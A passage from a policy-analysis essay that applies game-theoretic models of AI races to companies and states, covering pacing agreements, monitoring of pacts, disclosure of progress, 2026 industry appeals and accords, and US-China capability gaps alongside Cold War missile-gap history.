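A long lag does the most damage when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At higher risks, firms can tolerate a lot of secrecy, because a firm that cheated would also be exposed to the danger it created.

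This looks too reassuring because the model assumes that hidden technology is harmless until the firm deploys it, so cheating adds no risk for the cheating firm or anyone else during the lag. But an AI that its developer can't control might cause a disaster inside the laboratory, before any rival knew it existed.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having outside evaluators work within a company, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who tracked internal research would shorten or remove the lag.

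### The appeal of September 2026

Pacing had support inside the companies before their chief executives took it up. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The difficulty, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), was that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

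Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and asked for a slowdown now, partly on the grounds that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He writes that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, but that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he argues, so that prevention has time to keep up. This is nearly how Fudenberg and Koh define pacing in their model.

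Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace.

The effect of such an appeal depends on which range of risk the companies think they are in. If they privately think the risk is low, a promise to pace has no effect, since each would rather race even if all the others raced too. If they think the risk is in the middle range, public support can matter a great deal, even though it is easy to give. Each company's best choice then depends on what it expects the others to do, and the statements give it a reason to expect restraint. A chief executive who says that the danger has grown also tells rivals that he may have moved out of the range where he would always race.

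The laboratories in Gan's model are harder to persuade, since each would gain by breaking a shared pledge. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face the same temptation, but they can watch each other and retaliate. Four or more companies would all have to watch one another, and a single company that refused to hold back could restart the race.

By mid-September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) already described acting on the agreement as harder than reaching it. Critics also worried, as Fudenberg and Koh mention, that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

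In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators with the kind of access that employees have
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI
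- pacing itself

The proposal uses evaluators to address the lag and a speed limit to address the temptation to race. By the models' standards, it is much stronger than the original appeal, but Congress would have to enact it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

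None of this limits speed, but internal controls could still make each system safer at a given speed, which would be a higher safety level in the 2013 model. However, a signatory whose controls slow it down has the usual competitive reason to weaken them.

The audits could do more if they covered the progress of internal research and rivals learned the results, because they would then shorten the lag, as embedded evaluators would. Confirming that a company follows its own procedures doesn't show its rivals how fast it is progressing.

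The Accord might even make pacing a little less likely. When pacing could either succeed or fail, companies look for signs of what the others will do. Two weeks after the leading laboratories had all endorsed a slowdown, a ceremony about pressing ahead suggested that they might not slow down.

### When a pause suits each state

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each country's own interest. For two enemies, they find thresholds at which a disaster is about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. They assume that the loser gets nothing and that luck plays a small part. The next table shows what their formulas give when either assumption changes.

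| | Mutual pause possible above | Mutual pause certain above |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Moderate enemies, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Enemies, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Mild rivals, little luck | Always possible | 2.0 |

The moderate enemies lose 70 percent of the value of winning when their rival wins. The mild rivals lose 30 percent, as do the companies in the main example. Two such companies could always sustain a pause, but the model has only two players, so it doesn't cover a race among five.

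Doubling the role of luck does far more to make a pause certain than turning enemies into moderate enemies, and almost as much as turning them into mild rivals. Luck matters because nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible or how to build it, so a state that races may take the risk and still lose, while one that pauses as its rival races still has a fair chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of a disaster is rising. They cite the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that it should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. American polls are also weak evidence of how officials in Beijing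 see the danger, and the model requires both governments to see it.

### How long a pact between two states can last

A pause can be in both states' interest and still fail because one cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how long two countries could keep a pact to stop developing stronger AI, given that each must catch the other cheating in time to respond.

Gan's leader is six months ahead of its follower. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, not six, because it gets most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. If u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and both work at constant rates, then:

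catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

When copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the catch-up time is twice the lead. Gan defines the response window as the time left to act on a secret advance. It equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. For each country, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but 1.0 if the rival finds out and resumes racing. If the chance of discovery is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. It stops being attractive when q reaches 32 percent, so inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat.

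Monitoring must be more intensive when the window is shorter, because there is less time to find anything. Halving the window doubles the burden of adequate monitoring, and neither country will accept a burden greater than the 1.5 it gains from restraint.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
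| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The window shrinks even though neither country's AI has improved, because both keep adding chips during the pause. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. At month 18.9 the window falls below 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the pact is worth.

If monitoring costs half as much, the pact can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pact can't start. The pact can last only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if computing power doubles every three months.

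Restraint has a time limit in this model because computing power grows, so a pact that also froze the number of chips would remove the limit. A less demanding addition is to require both countries to do the same safety research. Gan finds that this makes restraint safer and so more valuable, and in the example it then lasts until month 25.5.

### Why near-equals have less time

A follower copies more slowly as it approaches a halted leader, but its own research speeds up as it accumulates chips. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so no pact is possible at the standard cost. At half that cost, a pact could at least begin.

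If the two countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats is ahead from the first day of cheating. A pact then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Restraint can last until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to dominate its rival, but it can't start if six months is enough.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, which is close to Gan's starting point. His results suggest that the United States and China would have less time for a pact if China, which has fewer chips, caught up in computing power.

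Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and two of his own checks give reason not to rely on the dates. When he replaces the assumed risks with those of his takeoff scenario, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather let the rival win than restart the race, so its threat to race would not deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat believable, and the pact can last from then until month 10.4.

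How much a pact would achieve also depends on whether the first country to finish could end the danger from the other's AI. Gan finds that if it could, a 24-month mutual pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the follower's programme continued, the risk would be 79 percent.

### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

A leader could also give the laggard something to lose. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard does not pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares its other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries are not diverting it to weapons.

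Under this pact, the laggard can still resume the race if the leader stops sharing, and that threat gives the leader a reason to continue. The pact can therefore enforce itself without either side having to monitor the other perfectly. If the leader offered cash instead, the laggard might not trust it to keep paying once it had won.

When the rewards of winning are high, the knowledge-sharing pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind probably poses too little threat for the leader to offer it a deal, while one that is almost level probably has too good a chance of winning to stay out of the race. Gan's model also rules out many pacts between near-equals, but there a wider gap always gives the leader more time, whereas a very wide gap would be a problem for the knowledge-sharing pact.

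### What companies and states each need

Companies have a major advantage over states because a government can force them to keep an agreement. If a law limited how fast companies could develop AI, a company wouldn't need to trust its competitors or threaten to race them. The regulator would need to see each company's internal work, which is the purpose of embedded evaluators. Without such a law, companies need much the same conditions as states to hold back: a risk they take seriously, quick detection of cheating, and few enough competitors to monitor.

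No authority can enforce a pact between two rival states, so it lasts only while each prefers keeping it to cheating. Each must also be able to verify that the other is complying. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an arrangement in which states would ban training runs above a certain size, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and let rivals check all of this. Military sites would be hard to check, since few governments would welcome foreign inspectors there.

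Barnett also notes that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year, so a fixed limit on training soon permits much stronger models. He therefore thinks a pact lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research as well. The pact would also have to come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few are enough to run it, and no country could prove it had deleted every copy.

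A bargain among companies also depends on one among states. Gan finds that if a foreign rival is racing, the common rule that works best for competing laboratories at home would let the rival overtake them after about 13.6 months. The best constant pace that keeps the lead puts 2.5 percent of computing power into research and leaves a global risk of 57 percent.

Some domestic rules would be worse than having none. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the laboratories most when their AI is most capable. The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent. But the foreign rival, which has done less safety research, catches up during the slowdown, and the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent.

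## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Competitors who want to hold back need to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each of two firms learns too slowly that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop. Researchers disagree about whether such knowledge also helps when competitors are racing. Armstrong and colleagues discuss it under the heading "The curse of too much information", but Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that rivals who know each other's capability race more safely unless the race is highly decisive. The comparison between companies and states depends on who is right, because when the 2013 formulas rate the company race as more dangerous, the reason is always that the companies know one another's progress and the states don't.

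### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose paper came out in print in 2024, keep most of the original model, with two states, but the higher score no longer wins for certain. If the scores (capability minus safety level, as before) are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability:

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m measures decisiveness. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time when m is 6 and 88 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model, in which the competitor with the higher score always wins. With public information, for instance, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e.

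Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, so each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth es, as before. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the half of races that it would have won anyway. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives:

s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1

In the 2013 model, equal rivals who know they are equal take no precautions, however mild their enmity. If luck also affects who wins, two companies with an enmity of 0.3 take full precautions as long as m is below about 6.7, while two states with an enmity of 1 do so only if m is 2 or less.

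### Distant rivals and close rivals

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who discover that they are close cut corners. The 2013 formulas show where one effect gives way to the other. Call the leader's capability x and the second team's y. With private information and two teams, the leader's safety level is x/(1 + e). With public information it is (x − y)/e. The second is higher when:

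y < x/(1 + e)

For two states with an enmity of 1, knowing each other's capability makes the race safer if the laggard has less than half the leader's capability. A leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 if it knows only its own capability. It raises that level to 0.7 if it learns that its rival is at 0.2, and lowers it to 0.1 if it learns that its rival is at 0.8.

For two companies with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard needs only to be below 77 percent of the leader's capability. In this model, the laggard is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the leader's level. Disclosure therefore helps in 77 percent of pairings of companies but in only half of pairings of states. (The exception is a leader with a capability of 1 + e or more. It takes full precautions when it knows nothing about its rival, so disclosure can only make it less careful.)

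Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect a laggard that learns it is far behind to give up and develop safely, but their formula limits this effect. When the higher score always wins, the laggard's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. A mildly hostile laggard therefore becomes more careful as the gap widens, but one with an enmity of 1 takes no precautions however far behind it is. People may not become more careful either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who lagged chose the unsafe option more often.

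### The crossover

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their main result with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In that example, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

Luck strengthens the case for disclosure because the two states' scores are closer when each knows the other's capability. If the higher score always wins, the leader in that case gives up just enough safety to stay level with its rival. A little luck makes such a close contest nearly a coin toss, so neither state can guarantee victory with a small cut in safety, and both become more careful. With private information, the scores in this example are 0.23 apart on average, so a little luck rarely changes the winner and the states barely change their behaviour.

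When m is 6, a state that takes no precautions has a 99.8 percent chance of beating an equally capable rival that takes them all. So the result does not require an especially random race.

The example uses a capability weight of 1.44. By the 2013 formulas, two states with an enmity of 0.9 are equally safe at that weight with private and public information, with a disaster probability of 49.5 percent. The extra danger of public information therefore appears once m passes 6 and disappears as m becomes very large. In the simulations, the risk with public information falls slightly once m is above about 20. If capability counted for more than in this example, public information would remain more dangerous however decisive the race became.

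### The same gap in the two races

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.1, both sides know it, and the higher score always wins. The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, where e is enmity. This gives 0.33 for the companies, whose enmity is 0.3, and 0.1 for the states, whose enmity is 1. The probability of disaster is 67 percent for the companies and 90 percent for the states.

The next table includes luck, with solutions to the two-competitor model at several values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not publish these figures. The last column is for two states that are much further apart.

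| Decisiveness (m) | Companies, gap 0.1 | States, gap 0.1 | States, gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 66% | 52% |
| 10 | 29% | 79% | 58% |
| 20 | 59% | 88% | 59% |
| Higher score always wins | 67% | 90% | 50% |

When m is 6, two companies can know that they are almost level and still take nearly full precautions. The states can't, because each has more than three times as much to lose from its rival's victory as a company does. Mild enmity and luck reinforce each other, so how dangerous it is for companies to know each other's progress depends heavily on how decisive their race is.

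Luck helps little when the states are 0.5 apart. At an m of 20, the laggard wins about one race in nine, with a safety level of only 0.06. When the higher score always wins, the leader is less careful than a mild rival would be, but the reckless laggard never gets to build its AI. This is probably why the risk with public information can fall as a race becomes extremely decisive.

### When to disclose

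Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend disclosure at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They expect decisiveness to rise as researchers learn what works, and they use the atomic bomb as their example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately. American spending rose to 0.4 percent of national output in 1944, and the share spent on safety fell.

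Firms may have their own reasons to follow this timing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which a firm that completes the first stage can announce it or conceal it. Announcing it passes some of the technology to the rival. Firms announce the success if it comes early, but not after a certain time. The model does not include disasters, so its match with the safest policy is a coincidence.

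States have less reason than companies to disclose their progress at any stage, and racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. How much rivals know about each other's progress therefore depends partly on enmity, although the models treat the two as separate.

Knowing more about what a rival is doing, as opposed to how capable it is, isn't always better either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm find out after a random delay that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes it more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped before stopping oneself. When firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, though a larger improvement restores it.

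### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, which differ in how far the laggard was behind a capable leader and in whether the laggard knew this.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South African bomb: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

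In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to convince the United States that it had already lost. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was weak and had no way to check, so it hurried to build its own missiles.

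The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month. Everyone could see it, and the United States was close behind. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as very urgent, but now he did. An American launch failed in December before another succeeded in January 1958.

South Africa built its bomb in secret, assembling the first in 1979 and five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far it had got, and no race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been cited as an example of laggards who know they are behind. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil have the skill to build nuclear weapons, but they accept that they could not win a race and instead take help with peaceful nuclear technology. North Korea, whose enmity is higher, did not make the same choice.

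These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each cell of the table and call them illustrations. They also don't measure how many precautions each state took, which is what the model predicts. Instead, they count missiles for the missile race and months for the satellite race.

The timing of the missile race also fits the model badly. By 1961, when better intelligence arrived, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Most of the build-up therefore came after Washington knew it was ahead, when it should have relaxed according to the model. The Manhattan Project raises the same problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear.

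The two cases from 1957 are also connected. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, traces the worst errors about Soviet missiles to a "somewhat panicked reaction" to Sputnik and the first Soviet missile test. So a public demonstration in the space race contributed to false beliefs in the missile race.

The treaty also has a simpler explanation. A country that breaks it can expect sanctions or worse, so it would have a reason to comply even if it knew nothing about anyone else's capability. Both superpowers were so far ahead of South Africa that it is hard to say which capable leader it was close to.

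Some historians doubt that each side's weapons programme is mainly a response to the other's. An article in War on the Rocks cites three Cold War studies, two of them highly classified, prompted by concern that this assumption had led to deeply flawed American policy. If domestic politics and military budgets drove much of the missile race, it offers little evidence about how information affects a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

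### When researchers change employers

Companies often learn about a rival's progress by hiring its researchers. A researcher who moves to a competitor reveals how far the old employer has got, which is the public-information case, but also brings skills and methods that help the new employer catch up. Revealing the old employer's progress can make the race safer, but helping the new employer catch up makes it more dangerous.

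Suppose that in the race between five companies with an enmity of 0.3, the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second company 0.5 and the rest less. If each company knows only its own capability, the leader's safety level is 0.9/2.2, or 0.41, and the disaster probability is 59 percent. If departing staff reveal every company's capability without helping rivals improve theirs, the leader learns that it is ahead by 0.4. Because this lead is larger than the enmity of 0.3, the leader takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

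Suppose the staff also help the second company improve. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the risk is 33 percent, which is still lower than under secrecy. If it shrinks to 0.1, the risk is 67 percent, and secrecy would have been safer. The risk equals that under secrecy at a gap of about 0.12, so in this example hiring from rivals reduces the danger unless it closes more than two-thirds of the original gap.

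Averaged over all possible capabilities, public information helps less. At a μ of 1, it lowers the five companies' risk only from 62 to 51 percent. If staff moving between companies also made half of the range of capability common to all of them, the risk would rise to 72 percent. Making about 30 percent of the range common would be enough to cancel the benefit of public information.

These figures are for races in which the higher score always wins. If luck moderately affects who wins, a narrow gap does far less harm among companies, as the 1 percent in the earlier table shows.

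Spying spreads knowledge of AI progress between states, as job changes do between companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games in which people play out an AI race, lists the theft of model weights or secret algorithms among the most common events across all the games. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who takes them learns what the leader has built and also gets a working copy.

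If two states with an enmity of 1 have the same capabilities as the companies, 0.9 and 0.5, the risk is 55 percent with private information. Knowing each other's capabilities raises it to 60 percent, because the laggard has more than half the leader's capability. A theft that also narrowed the gap to 0.1 would raise it to 90 percent. Knowledge and a narrower gap therefore both increase the risk between hostile states, whereas knowledge alone greatly reduces it between mildly hostile companies.

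### Whether states overrate each other

The private-information case assumes that each state knows the range of capabilities its rival might have and how likely each one is. Governments with poor intelligence may instead consistently overestimate or underestimate a rival. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, argue that mistaken fears have led the United States to rush into military technologies it didn't necessarily need.

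Under the 2013 formulas, such a mistake does not always lead states to take fewer precautions. A state with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), which does not depend on μ, the maximum capability. If both states thought this maximum was twice as high, neither would take fewer precautions, because a higher maximum lowers a state's chance of winning and its gain from a small cut in safety by the same proportion.

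Raising the floor on capability does lower safety. If both states believe that neither can have a capability below 0.4, the safety level becomes (x − 0.4)/(1 + e). A state with a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 1 then lowers its safety level from 0.45 to 0.25. Without weak rivals to beat, it sees less chance of winning, and so less chance of bearing the risk it adds by cutting safety.

Overestimating a rival is worse if a state is confident about the rival's exact position. A leader at 0.9 that believes its rival is at 0.8, when the rival is really at 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.4, which raises the probability of disaster from 60 to 90 percent.

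American estimates of Soviet forces show how this can happen. Garthoff reports that in December 1957 intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They had earlier projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, apart from about 50 used as tankers. He blames thin information and a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean building more forces than necessary.

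That reasoning is less sound in an AI race. A state that overestimates a rival's missiles mostly wastes money, but one that overestimates a rival's AI takes fewer precautions with its own, and is among the victims if its system fails.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that the projections showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it was likely to build. The Defense Department did not present a probable figure until January 1960. In terms of the formulas, politicians treated an upper limit as the exact position. This reading also served the Air Force, which gained from high estimates, and John F. Kennedy, who used them in his presidential campaign. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

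Better intelligence quickly corrected the numbers. After satellites photographed Soviet sites in 1961, a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

Poor information can also make governments underrate a rival. From 1963 to 1968, U.S. intelligence agencies counted existing Soviet missiles well but badly underestimated future numbers, because they assumed that Moscow wanted only enough to deter an attack. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 launchers for mid-1970, and the Soviet Union had 1,371. Garthoff also finds signs that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated Western strength and aggressiveness, so each side probably overestimated the other in the 1950s.

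Both kinds of error could recur with AI. A government can test a rival's released models, much as it can count launchers by satellite, but it has to guess at unreleased work and future plans, which American analysts misjudged in both decades. If analysts assume the worst again, each state will act as if its rival were close behind, and the race between states will carry the risks of a small gap even when the real gap is large.

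## How many, how hostile and how well informed the real competitors are

The main comparison assumed five mildly hostile companies that know one another's progress and two bitterly hostile states that don't. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the assumed numbers of competitors fairly well and the assumptions about information in part, but it reveals very little about how high enmity is.

### Companies near the lead

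The number of leading companies depends on the cutoff used, and it can change within weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six companies had a model above 50 on the testing firm's Intelligence Index in mid-July, up from two in early June. Raising the cutoff to 55 would leave three companies, Anthropic at 60, OpenAI at 59 and the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI at 57. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, scored 54, while Meta and China's Z.ai scored 51 each.

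Google is missing from that list, but in November *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared its Gemini 4 Neon with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on its benchmark, whereas Artificial Analysis ranked that model second, so even the leader depends on the test.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more developers. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a rough way to convert points into months. The next table does this for each developer's best score up to June 2026.

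| Developer | Best score | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | Less than 1 |
| Google | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot AI | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | 148.9 | 11 |

Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are about ten points wide, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The positions also change quickly. Within five weeks, Moonshot AI had the third-best model on the other index, and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, was fourth among developers.

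Five companies is therefore a reasonable middle value, but anything from two to nine is defensible. At a capability weight of 1, the disaster probability in the 2013 formulas rises from 27 percent with two companies to 68 percent with nine.

The top two companies also look closer than the model predicts. If nine companies drew their capabilities at random and ended up spread over 12 points, the leader would be about 1.5 points ahead on average, but OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points. Near-ties are the dangerous case when information is public, though these scores are too imprecise to show that the two companies were really nearly tied.

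### The American lead over China

Since 2023, American companies have built every model that topped Epoch AI's index. Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

Other measures suggest a smaller gap. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a British government study of cyberattack skills in open-weight models, which have publicly available weights. Two leading Chinese ones performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap fell from 9 percent in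 May to 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent by October, though the Chinese state owns that newspaper.

A small percentage gap on a benchmark can hide a large one on harder tasks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). It did much worse in the tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

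It is also unclear whether the gap between the U.S. and China is narrowing or widening. In September, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Associated Press, 2026) described a narrowing U.S. lead. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that China's lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

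### Two states or nine companies

A two-player model, with the United States and China as the players, describes the race between countries well. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Medium 3 from the French company Mistral scored about 12 points below OpenAI's o3, which came out three weeks earlier. That is a lag of roughly ten months, and Mistral was also behind the best Chinese developers.

But neither country has a single programme. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the Chinese frontier. Three large firms from other parts of the technology industry have since joined them, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. The table of scores above lists five American companies and four Chinese ones.

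If companies decide how much care to take, the race between the countries is closer to the combined race calculated earlier, which had three companies on each side and was more dangerous than either original race. It would become a two-player race if each government took control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a step in that direction, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

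### What a losing company loses

For companies, the main uncertainty in the enmity formula 1 − k + h is k, the share of the value of winning that a loser keeps.

Today's market suggests that k is high, because buyers can hardly tell the leading products apart. In the March 2026 ratings that Stanford HAI reports, people compared answers from pairs of models and voted for the better one. Anthropic scored 1,503, OpenAI 1,481 and DeepSeek 1,424, which implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent. A close second can also compete on price. In July, OpenAI's best model was one point behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.04 per test task, while Anthropic's cost $2.75.

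Arbel and Tokson mention an internal memo by a senior Google engineer arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that rivals can't copy. If that is right, a losing company keeps most of its business. But this evidence is about competition over current products. There is only opinion about what a company would keep if a rival built an AI that could do nearly all work.

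Companies' conduct towards one another is mixed. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. The largest laboratories later jointly endorsed a slower pace. Lawsuits and hiring raids don't show how hostile the companies are, because companies would fight over money and people at an enmity of 0.3 as well as at the 0.75 that Gan's numbers imply. The higher figure is enough to make their race the more dangerous one.

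American companies seem more hostile to Chinese rivals than to one another. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that actions that "slow geopolitical rivals" are important. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Yet *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers at American companies also work with Chinese open models. It found almost no mention of those models in American patents, perhaps because company lawyers are more cautious about what patents disclose.

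### Hostility between states, in words and conduct

American politicians often describe defeat as total. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, has warned that a country that lags in AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. Both are claiming that k is low, whereas Vance's fear of enslavement was about h, the harm the winner does.

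But enmity is a measure of how bad defeat would be relative to an AI disaster, and neither Trump nor Schumer compares the two in these remarks. Some of the rhetoric also has a domestic purpose. Senator Ted Cruz invoked the race with China when arguing against European-style regulation, and advertisements for a ban on state AI laws did the same.

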